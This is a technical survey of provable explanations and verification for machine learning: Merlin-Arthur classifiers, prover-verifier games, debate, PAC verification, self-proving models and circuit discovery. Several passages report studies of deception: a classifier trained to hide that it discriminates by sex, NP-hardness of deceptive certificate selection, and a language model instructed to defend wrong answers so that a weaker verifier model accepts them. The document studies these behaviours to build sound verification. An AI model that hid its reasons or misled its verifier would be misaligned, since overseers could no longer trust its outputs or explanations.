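Merlin and Arthur together form a Merlin-Arthur classifier, and Merlin's feature is the explanation that comes with each decision. The classifier doesn't explain an existing network.

### From error rates to precision

Let c(x) be the class of an input x, and let M(y) be the feature that Merlin selects for an input y. Merlin's average precision is

Pr(M) = E_y[ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ) ].

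To compute average precision, we draw a random input y, let Merlin select one of its features, and measure how often another random input with this feature has the same class as y. The sea-and-sky code has an average precision of 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

It is hard to measure this directly for complex data, since a feature large enough to indicate the class will usually occur only once in the dataset. One could generate other inputs that share the feature, but nobody knows how to bound the error of the model that generates them. The theorem avoids this problem by using the two error rates:

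Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B).

B is the class imbalance, the probability of the more common class divided by that of the less common one. The relative success rate α compares Morgana with Merlin, and the asymmetric feature correlation κ is a property of the dataset.

To see where the fraction comes from, suppose B, κ and α are all 1. Merlin convinces Arthur that a photograph shows a boat for a share 1 − ε_c of boat photographs, and Morgana does so for a share ε_s of island photographs. Of all the photographs for which Arthur answers "boat", a share

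ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

therefore shows islands. The theorem also subtracts ε_c to allow for the inputs on which Merlin fails.

The relative success rate, α, matters because Arthur may look sound only when Morgana searches badly. Morgana could fool Arthur on every island photograph that contains a feature with which Merlin convinces him of "boat". To get α, we divide the rate at which she does fool him on these photographs by the rate at which Merlin succeeds on boat photographs that contain such a feature. We do the same with the classes swapped and take the lower value. If Merlin always succeeds and Morgana succeeds one time in ten, α is 0.1, and the bound multiplies the measured soundness error by 10.

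With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and balanced classes, the bound gives

- 1 − 0.05 − 0.02/0.97 ≈ 0.93 if κ/α = 1, and
- 1 − 0.05 − 0.2/1.15 ≈ 0.78 if κ/α = 10.

Lowering the average precision from 0.93 to 0.78 greatly weakens what is guaranteed about the features. An average of 0.93 guarantees that at least 72% of inputs get a feature with precision of at least 0.75, while an average of 0.78 guarantees this for only about 10% of inputs. The class of a random input carries one bit of information. Merlin's features provide at least 0.63 bits of it on average when the average precision is 0.93, but may provide only 0.23 bits when it is 0.78.

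### Why correlation matters

Wäldchen and colleagues use a dataset with six kinds of fish and six kinds of fruit to show why the bound needs κ.

| Class | Images with one object | Images with many objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six images, each with a different fish | One image with all six fruits |
| B | Six images, each with a different fruit | One image with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails only for the two images with many objects, where Merlin has nothing suitable to send. Morgana can also fool Arthur only on those two images. Each class has seven images, so both error rates are 1/7. Yet each kind of fish or fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so every feature Merlin sends has a precision of 1/2.

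Ignoring correlation by setting κ to 1 would give a lower bound of 5/7, or about 0.71, on average precision, which is false. The two error rates are low because the fish are spread over six images in class A but crowded into one in class B. Merlin can therefore use fish for nearly all of class A, while Morgana can use them for only one image.

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this crowding. For a set F of features, such as the six fish, it compares how often a feature appears in each class among the images that contain at least one feature from F. The share of these images that contain a salmon is 1 in class B, because the only image with any fish contains all six, and 1/6 in class A, so the ratio is 6. In general, each image is assigned the highest ratio among the features from F that it contains, and these ratios are averaged over the images of one class that contain a feature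 from F. κ is the largest such average over all choices of class and F. With κ = 6, the bound falls to 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5.

With 99 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, but each feature would still predict the class no better than a coin flip. High completeness and soundness on test data are therefore not enough to show that the features are informative.

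κ is difficult to find for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of features in a single input, but this limit is usually far too high to be useful. If the features are square patches of a fixed size, a 28-by-28-pixel image may have several hundred of them. For κ = 700, the bound in our numerical example drops to about 0.01. If Merlin can send any set of pixels, the limit is exponential in the number of pixels.

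A second theorem doesn't need κ, but its guarantee leaves out some inputs. Suppose that, even against a perfect Morgana, Arthur can keep the share of inputs on which either prover causes an error to at most ε. Then we can remove at most a share ε of the inputs so that Merlin's features exactly determine the class of all the others. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, we would remove the two images with many objects, after which a fish does indicate class A.

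Arthur also has to judge each feature on its own. If he sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together, he can always be right even when Merlin's are uninformative. Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, with (3,4), (5,6) and so on in class A and (3,2), (5,4) and so on in class B. Apart from the ends of the list, each number occurs in one pair of each class, so it has a precision of 1/2. Merlin always sends the smaller number of the pair, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that fits everything he sees. For (3,4), Merlin sends 3, which fits both (3,4) and (3,2), so Arthur correctly picks (3,4). Morgana can only repeat the 3 or send the 4, and neither changes his answer. If Arthur saw only the 4, he would wrongly pick (5,4).

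### Can a dishonest classifier hide its reasons?

Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained Merlin and Arthur to accept men and reject women, and let Merlin send only one feature. They then penalised Merlin for sending the feature "sex", as a firm might to hide discrimination.

| Required soundness | Penalty for showing "sex" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Merlin sent "sex" and the classifier discriminated openly |
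| None | 3.5 | Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and the classifier still discriminated |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Merlin sent "sex" again |
| At least 90% | 10 | Merlin hid "sex", but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

The second row uses the same kind of code as the sea-and-sky example, and Morgana can break it by sending education for women and working hours for men. Once the training required soundness, the classifier could no longer both discriminate and hide it.

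The researchers removed marital status and relationship from the data for this experiment because both correlate strongly with sex. If these features were included, Merlin could use them to communicate sex, and Morgana couldn't prevent it, because the features are informative about sex. Someone would still have to decide whether using them is discrimination.

They also compared the bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 2 and 4. Small sets of pixels often recur across images, so the researchers could estimate their precision directly. One piece of a 4, for example, occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large features but far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. The researchers take this as evidence that κ/α was small, but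 they call for tests on other datasets. Two classes of digits are much simpler than the data that today's networks handle.

In an audit, the auditor would supply Morgana. The measured soundness error applies only to that Morgana, not to every possible one, so α has to account for the difference. If the firm's Merlin has much more computing power than the auditor's Morgana, α may be low, and the auditor has no direct way to measure it. When there are few features, the auditor can avoid this problem by trying every possible selection. The full census data has 14 features, so there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven.

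A dishonest firm might also look for features that exploit a high κ, but *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves that finding them is NP-hard in general. In this problem, Merlin and Arthur cooperate to minimize average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above required levels.

The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the k nodes in a network with the most links among them. Each node becomes an input outside the class, and each link becomes two inputs in the class. For each link, Merlin can choose between two features. The honest one occurs only in the link's two inputs. The deceptive one also occurs in the inputs for the two nodes the link joins, so its precision is 1/2. If the soundness requirement allows Arthur to be wrong about at most k nodes, Merlin can use deceptive features only for links among some k nodes. To deceive as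 much as possible, he has to find the k nodes with the most links among them.

Under a further conjecture about such networks, no fast algorithm can guarantee to get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of possible features. This is weak protection, because m^(1/8) is only about 5.6 for a million features. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and in the fish-and-fruit dataset the deceptive strategy is easy to find. Wäldchen himself warns that the results do not rule out deception.

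### Provers that can send any message

Merlin and Morgana can only point to parts of the input. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover, which can send any message and always argues for "yes". The prover is therefore helpful when the correct answer is "yes" and deceptive when it is "no". The verifier is a weaker network whose goal is to answer correctly.

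Whether this produces honest proofs depends on which side commits to a strategy first. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither side has a reason to change, given the order of play.

- If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, and never learns to check anything.
- If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in the messages that gives away the answer. The prover then does best by sending messages that contain no information.
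- If both commit at the same time and see the problem afterwards, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium. But a verifier that ignores all messages can be part of an equilibrium too.
- If the verifier commits first and sees the problem afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, provided that one exists. A verifier with a flaw could always do better by switching to a sound protocol, because the prover would respond with correct proofs.

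Because the fourth case takes a lot of computation, Anil and colleagues trained both networks together, which corresponds to the third. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10-pixel image but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the plus was the wrong colour, the prover sent the location of the most misleading patch, and the verifier rejected it.

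To test soundness, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also used an optimiser to search directly for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier's "yes" answers were all correct against the retrained prover, and 99% were correct against the optimised messages. When a verifier had instead been trained with a prover that always helped, none of its "yes" answers were correct in either test. The theorem covers every prover at an equilibrium, but these tests cover only the attacks tried, and the researchers acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find.

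Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the theorem about verifiers who commit first depends on restrictions on the strategies. Without these restrictions, some problems have equilibria that are not valid proof systems and valid proof systems that are not equilibria. Their own game fixes this by having the verifier minimise its worst error instead of its average error. The worst error is the verifier's highest probability of rejecting any true claim plus its highest probability of accepting any false one. If the problem has a valid proof system, the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first are exactly the valid systems. Soundness then holds against every prover that the game allows.

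The verifier in this game can also ask questions. A verifier that receives a single message from the prover can check problems in NP, while several rounds of messages let it check, in principle, every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. To check whether two graphs have the same structure, for example, the verifier can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. In an experiment on small graphs, verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify nearly all cases correctly, while verifiers in the single-message game did not improve.

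Hammond and Adam-Day also trained language models to check computer programs. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. A verifier that could question the prover was around 11% more accurate than one trained to work alone. Part of this advantage may have come from a flaw in the training method, because a modified method made the lone verifier much more accurate.

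These experiments used ordinary training instead of the worst-case objective in the theorem, and they measured soundness only against the provers used in training. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods do not guarantee safety in their current form. They add that this kind of training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, which could make it better at manipulating people.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. If both play optimally, a judge with limited computing power can in principle decide any problem in PSPACE. Soundness holds against every dishonest debater only if the opponent can find the flaw in the argument and show it to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a version called prover-estimator debate in 2025, partly to deal with arguments whose flaws are too well hidden.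 According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the theorem for this version establishes that the prover's claims are correct most of the time at equilibrium. It assumes that the estimator has more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, and that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in its steps don't overturn the conclusion. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step, and the theorems assume that everyone knows which steps those are.

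### Language models and people as verifiers

Language models can also play prover and verifier without any special training. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the exchange can last up to 12 rounds. The aim is to identify reliable answers. Sedoc and colleagues state that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over, because either model can make mistakes.

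*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses such dialogues to estimate how often verifiers accept right and wrong answers. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
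|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

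Haiku's verdicts were useful on GPQA Diamond, where 93.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Sedoc and colleagues report a lower figure, 84.2%, for the same two models, with a larger share of answers accepted. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check such difficult claims.

Most of these wrong answers were presumably honest mistakes. To test deception, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of cases. When they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model, the rate was 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. The test covers only two instructions to one model, so it doesn't show how often the best possible deceiver would succeed.

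A guarantee against every prover requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover responds. Zhang and colleagues develop a theory of such checks for human verifiers, who may make mistakes. Suppose a language model outputs a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and repeatedly checks one at random.

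For each check, let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes if the organiser carries out the check correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that they do so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every passed check. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the expected score cannot rise, so the score reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This bound holds against every prover, even one that adapts its answers to the dialogue.

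With 100 requirements, of which one might be violated, q is 0.99. If c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passed checks, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once. The theory also gives a lower bound on the probability that the organiser accepts a true claim, based on the probability of carrying out every check correctly. Here that probability is at most 0.9³³², practically zero. The actual probability of accepting a true claim may be much higher, since a mistake in checking doesn't always lead to rejection.

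Some claims allow much stronger checks. Suppose the model outputs C as the product of the matrices A and B. The verifier can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than computing AB. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2. Five such checks, with independent random choices of r and exact arithmetic, would miss an error with probability at most 1/32.

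In an illustrative calculation by Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies A and B directly has a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result by mistake. If they spread the same total effort over five random checks, that chance is at most 3.3%, and they accept a correct result with probability at least 91%. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is and were not tested with people. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, the chance of accepting a wrong result that way is at most 3.4%, and a correct result passes with probability at least 96.6%, so there is little reason to split the work into random checks.

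## Can an explanation prove that a prediction is correct?

An explanation of why a model gave an output doesn't prove that the output is right. "Income and savings suffice" would still explain our applicant's approval if the applicant later defaulted. Showing that the approval was right takes evidence about the world, such as who has repaid in the past. Conversely, a check on a matrix product can show that the product is right without showing how a language model computed it.

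### Proofs from training data

Suppose people repay their loans if and only if they have at least k of the three features, and the bank doesn't know k. Its records include a borrower who had only one of the features, an income, and repaid. Then k is at most 1, so our applicant, who has two features, will repay as well. Given the assumption, this borrower's record proves that the approval is right.

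Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, turn this idea into a general definition. Let H be a hypothesis class, and let b be a budget for the number of training examples that may have the wrong label. A set S′ of training examples is a certificate that the input x has label y if

h(x) = y for every h in H that makes at most b mistakes on S′.

At least one function in H must also make at most b mistakes on S′, since otherwise S′ would certify every label. If the true function is in H and at most b training examples are wrong, the condition covers the true function, so y is the correct label.

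With b = 1, one borrower is no longer enough for a proof, because that record may be the wrong one. Two such borrowers are enough, since any k that makes our applicant default misclassifies both. A certificate always needs at least b + 1 examples, because every function makes at most b mistakes on b examples, so b examples can't rule any function out.

### How long can a certificate be?

Linear classifiers have short certificates. Consider halfspaces through the origin, where each function has a weight vector w and labels x positive if w·x ≥ 0 and negative otherwise. Suppose that (3,1) is a positive training example and (1,−2) a negative one. Then (2,3) must be positive, because

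w·(2,3) = w·(3,1) − w·(1,−2),

and for any w that fits both examples, the first term is at least 0 and the second subtracts a negative number.

We reverse the sign of every negative example and leave the positive ones unchanged. The training data force x to be positive exactly when x is a sum of the resulting vectors with nonnegative weights. Otherwise, some plane through the origin separates x from all of them, which gives a classifier that fits the data and labels x negative. If there are d features, any such sum needs at most d of the vectors, by Carathéodory's theorem. With 20 features, a certificate therefore needs at most 20 examples, even if the training set contains millions.

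The VC dimension of this class is also d, but a class of singletons shows that the VC dimension doesn't limit the length of certificates in general. Suppose exactly one of 100 accounts is fraudulent, and H contains one function for each account, which labels only that account fraudulent. The VC dimension is 1, because no function labels two accounts fraudulent. If the training data show that accounts 1 to 99 are honest, account 100 must be the fraudulent one. The proof needs all 99 examples, because without the example for account 57, say, that account could be the fraudulent one instead. With n accounts, the proof needs n − 1 examples.

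The hollow star number determines the length. A hollow star is a list of labelled examples that no function in H fits, but that some function in H fits once any one example is removed. The hollow star number s is the length of the longest hollow star. All 100 accounts with the label "honest" form a hollow star, so s is 100 in that class. For halfspaces through the origin, s is d + 1.

Blum and colleagues prove that if the training data contain no errors and determine the label of x, then some set of s − 1 training examples is enough to determine it. For some training sets, no smaller set is enough.

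To prove the upper bound, we take the smallest certificate for x, which has k examples, and add x with the wrong label. No function in H fits this longer list, because any function that fits the certificate gives x the right label. If we remove x, the true function fits the rest. If we instead remove one of the certificate's examples, the remaining k − 1 are too few to force the right label, so some function in H fits them and gives x the wrong label. The longer list is therefore a hollow star, so k + 1 is at most s.

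The lower bound comes from removing one example from the longest hollow star and using it as the new input. The other s − 1 examples force the opposite of its original label, and no smaller subset of them does.

A version of the theorem also holds when up to b examples may be wrong, with a hollow star number adapted to b. In the fraud example, the longest certificate then has (b + 1)(n − 1) examples. For halfspaces, the worst-case length is still unknown. But if the training data are random and plentiful, (b + 1)(s − 1) examples are enough for any class. These examples form b + 1 separate certificates, and a function that makes at most b mistakes must be correct on every example in at least one of them. With 20 features and b = 5, this takes 120 examples.

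### How much data does it take?

A certificate exists only once the training data determine the label of x. How soon this happens depends on the certificate coefficient ε_x, which is the lowest error rate among the functions in H that give x the wrong label. If all of these functions are wrong about many other inputs too, random data will soon rule them out.

Suppose the true rule for repayment is k = 2 and all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely. Only k = 3 and k = 4 give our applicant the wrong label. The rule k = 3 is wrong about the three kinds of applicant with exactly two features, so ε_x is 3/8. We can reuse the PAC learning bound with ε_x in place of ε. With five threshold rules and δ = 0.05, the bound is (8/3)·(ln 5 + ln 20), which rounds up to 13 random examples.

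For a class with VC dimension d, the number of examples needed is at most on the order of

(b + d·log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x.

Blum and colleagues show that no general bound can be better than this by more than a constant factor.

The coefficient can be tiny even for linear classifiers. In an example adapted from their paper, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in 100 dimensions and all labelled positive, and x lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A halfspace that just excludes x is wrong about fewer than one in 20 million inputs. Until the training data include one of those inputs, this halfspace fits the data perfectly and x has no certificate. A certificate for x needs only 101 examples, but the bank would have to collect tens of millions to find them.

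### Is the true function in the class?

The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to H. This is false for loans, whatever H is, because two borrowers with identical features can differ in whether they repay. To allow for such cases, Blum and colleagues suggest setting the budget b to the number of mistakes that the best function in H makes. The certificate then proves what the best function predicts, which may differ from what happens. Certificates also get long. If the best function is wrong about 5% of 10,000 borrowers, b is 500, and every certificate needs at least 501 examples.

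It is hard to choose H for deep networks. A class of only linear classifiers almost certainly doesn't contain the true function for a task such as recognising objects in photographs. The class of all functions that a large network can compute may well contain it, but large networks can fit even random labels, so some function in this class will typically fit all the training data and give a new input x the wrong label. Then nothing can certify x's label unless x is already in the training data. The same happens with the class of all 256 loan rules, where only a past borrower with the same three features can certify our applicant's label.

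A useful class would have to be narrow enough to determine the labels of new inputs and still contain the true labeling function. The accuracy of trained networks on new data suggests that real tasks have regularities such a class could capture, but it doesn't show which class to specify.

### Verifying that a model is nearly the best in its class

One can also drop the assumption that H contains the truth and ask only whether a model is about as good as any in H. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) motivates this question with a buyer who pays someone else to collect data and train a model. Suppose the bank buys a model and finds it 80% accurate on new applicants. The test doesn't show whether another model of the same kind would have reached 95%. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the training program as promised doesn't show this either, because the data may have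 been poor or the training may have got stuck at a poor solution.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call their solution PAC verification. Let L(h) be the probability that h is wrong about a random labelled example, and L(H) the lowest such error rate in the class. The prover and the verifier can each draw examples, and they exchange messages until the verifier accepts a hypothesis h or rejects. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

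- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier accepts some h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts an h that violates this inequality with probability at most δ.

The verifier is meant to need much less data than learning would take. If some function in H makes no mistakes, the verifier only has to test the proposed h on a number of examples on the order of 1/ε², however large the VC dimension is. Otherwise, the verifier also needs evidence that every function in H makes many mistakes.

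Such evidence can be short. Suppose H consists of the rules "predict repayment if income is at least t", and the seller offers a rule with an error rate of 12%. The seller points out that 10% of applicants earn less than 20,000 and repay, while another 10% earn more than 30,000 and default. A rule with t above 20,000 is wrong about the whole first group, and a rule with a lower t is wrong about the whole second group. Every rule in H therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, so the seller's is within two percentage points of the best. The bank can check both percentages on a modest sample.

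Now suppose that each of d regions has its own income threshold. The VC dimension is d, and learning takes a number of examples proportional to d. The seller sends two groups for each region, and the bank tests all the claimed percentages together by checking whether its own sample looks like a draw from the claimed distribution. This takes only about √d examples. With 10,000 regions, √d is 100, though constants and logarithmic factors make the actual number larger. The guarantee is also a little weaker, since the accepted rule may have an error rate of up to 2·L(H) + ε. But learning takes about d examples even under this guarantee, so the weaker guarantee doesn't explain why the bank needs fewer examples.

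For another class, verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. The class has about d² possible inputs, and its functions are a random selection of those that output 1 for exactly half of the inputs. Suppose the correct label is always 1. Each function is then wrong on the inputs it labels 0, so the best function is the one whose 0-labeled inputs occur least often. To confirm that a function is nearly the best, the verifier has to know a good deal about how often different inputs occur. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the verifier has to output a function from the class, this takes on the order of d examples, whatever the prover knows or sends. Learning takes the same number, up to logarithmic factors.

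A verifier can also use a weaker kind of data than a learner needs. Consider functions that are sums of a few products of features, such as the two-out-of-three rule. Under a common assumption, no fast algorithm can learn this class from random examples alone, but a fast algorithm can learn it with queries. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover makes the queries, and the verifier has only random examples. The verifier includes requests whose answers it already has from its own examples, so it can catch a prover that gives false answers. The guarantee covers uniformly random inputs.

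*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) extends the definition from learning to other statistical procedures. It also proves a lower bound that grows like √d for classes of VC dimension d, so the saving in the example with d regions is close to the largest possible.

A verified model can still be wrong about a particular applicant. If the best model in the class is 80% accurate, one in five of its decisions is wrong, and the proof doesn't show which ones. Proofs that derive a network's overall accuracy from its weights have the same limitation.

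### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to prove that each of its answers is correct. A verifier V, written by hand for one task, checks the proofs. For every input, an honest prover must be able to get V to accept the correct answer, and no prover may get V to accept a wrong answer with probability above a small number s. A model's verifiability is the probability that V accepts its answer and proof on a random input. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

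Verifiability is an average over inputs, so the model may fail to prove some of its answers. The protection against wrong answers holds for every input, including inputs unlike any in training. A Merlin-Arthur classifier lacks this protection, since its verifier is a trained network whose error rates can only be estimated from test data.

In their experiment, the task is to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1·212 − 1·159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 1·212 − 1·159, so none can be greater than 53. No coefficients can make a wrong answer pass, so s is 0.

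The researchers trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then feedback from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, some steps of the calculation, and proofs | 98.6% | 96.0% |

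For the third row, the model generated its own answers and proofs, and training reinforced those that the verifier accepted. This method needs no examples of valid proofs, but it only works if the model already succeeds some of the time. Training took more than a month on one graphics processor. It started from a weaker model than the one in the second row. Amit and colleagues report that model's starting verifiability as 40% in one place and 48% in another.

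The steps in the last row come from Euclid's algorithm, which computes the coefficients by repeated division. The models were trained on only the first few steps, up to a fixed cutoff, but they proved more answers correct than they could have if they had only learned to carry out that many steps.

Amit and colleagues also prove that training on valid proofs works, with a number of examples that grows with the square of the proof's length. They assume that the probability of reproducing a valid proof is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

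Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on feedback from a verifier, has since become a standard way to train large language models. Amit and colleagues describe it as an implementation of their method. In much of this work, however, the program that gives the reward compares the model's answer with a stored solution. This can improve the model, but it can't prove the answer to a new question, which has no stored solution. Systems that write formal proofs, such as AlphaGeometry for olympiad geometry problems, come closer to the definition.

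Hammond and Adam-Day point out that PAC verification and self-proving models both rely on hand-designed verifiers. A self-proving model also needs a task where a program can check the answer with the model's help. In principle, this includes every problem in PSPACE, but not predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan, because no calculation can settle that in advance.

### Proofs that play no part in the answer

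In the GCD experiment, the model writes its answer before the proof, so the written proof cannot have influenced the answer. For 38.5% of pairs, the model in the second row of the table gave the correct GCD but failed to write a valid proof.

Earlier work suggests how this can happen. The transformers in *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) were trained only on answers, and they learned GCDs in sudden batches, one prime power at a time. One model learned the GCDs 25, 50, 75 and 100 together, and much later 8, 24, 40 and 72. In these basic experiments, the primes were factors of the number base in which the inputs were written. This looks more like recognising a multiple of 25 by its last two digits than like using Euclid's algorithm.

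A self-proving model might find the GCD from such patterns and work out the coefficients separately. The verifier would still accept the proof, because it checks only the arithmetic. The guarantee has to hold against every prover, so the check can't depend on how a prover finds its answers.

Training-data certificates are also independent of the model. A bank's network might approve people because of their postcode, and the bank could still attach a valid certificate to an approval if the data on its past borrowers supported it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the certificate would prove that the applicant will repay, but an auditor could not use it to find out whether the postcode had decided the case.

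## What makes a circuit inside a network a correct explanation, and can it be found?

An auditor has to look inside the network to find out whether the postcode decided a case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. Many of their explanations are network circuits, which are subsets of the network's components, such as single units or groups of them, that supposedly carry out some behaviour.

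The network that checks pairs for our bank has one hidden unit for each pair of features. Each unit outputs 1 if the applicant has both features and 0 otherwise. The network approves if the three outputs add up to more than 0.4. For our applicant with income and savings, only the income-savings unit outputs 1, so this unit looks like the explanation of the approval.

To test whether a circuit explains a network's decision on an input, we keep the circuit's units, replace the outputs of all the others, and check whether the decision stays the same. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for that input. Such a circuit resembles a sufficient reason, with units in place of features. A circuit can be sufficient for some given inputs or for all possible inputs.

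### What replaces the removed units?

The output unit still adds three numbers, so the removed units need some value. Researchers often set them to zero or to their average over many inputs. They also use patching, which copies in the units' values from a different input. The table shows the smallest sufficient circuits for our applicant and for someone who has only an income.

| Value of the removed units | Approval of (1,1,0) | Refusal of (1,0,0) |
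|---|---|---|
| Zero | The income-savings unit | No units |
| Average over all eight applicants | No units | Any two units |
| Values from any applicant, whichever we pick | The income-savings unit | All three units |

If removed units are set to zero, the network refuses by default, so a refusal needs no explanation. If they are set to their averages, it approves by default, because each average is 1/4 and the three add up to 3/4. In the last row, the decision has to stay the same whichever applicant supplies the removed units' values. If we remove even one unit, its value could come from an applicant with all three features, and the network would approve.

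Critics of using zero object that the value is arbitrary and that a unit may never output it in normal use. Averages have a similar problem, since no unit in this network outputs 1/4. The last row uses only values that occur, but it requires more than most people mean by "this unit caused the decision".

A circuit can also matter because it is necessary. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a set of units as necessary if it shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. If we use averages, any two units together are necessary for refusing (1,0,0), but no single unit is, because the other two are sufficient without it.

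### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network is always sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "small" and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units:

- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.
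- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units output 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals x₂. Suppose removed units count as 0 and a circuit has to output x₂ for every input.

A circuit is quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one unit whose removal breaks it. The circuit of all six units qualifies because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ does nothing. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single unit breaks it. The first five units form such a circuit, even though v₁ alone is sufficient. A circuit is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, as with {v₂, v₄}. A circuit is cardinally minimal if no sufficient circuit has fewer units, as with {v₁}.

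### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Adolfi and colleagues classify these problems for multilayer perceptrons. They treat single units as the components and set removed units to zero unless the problem specifies another value.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
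| Can patching at most k units produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a necessary set of at most k units? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal and sufficient? | P | Open |

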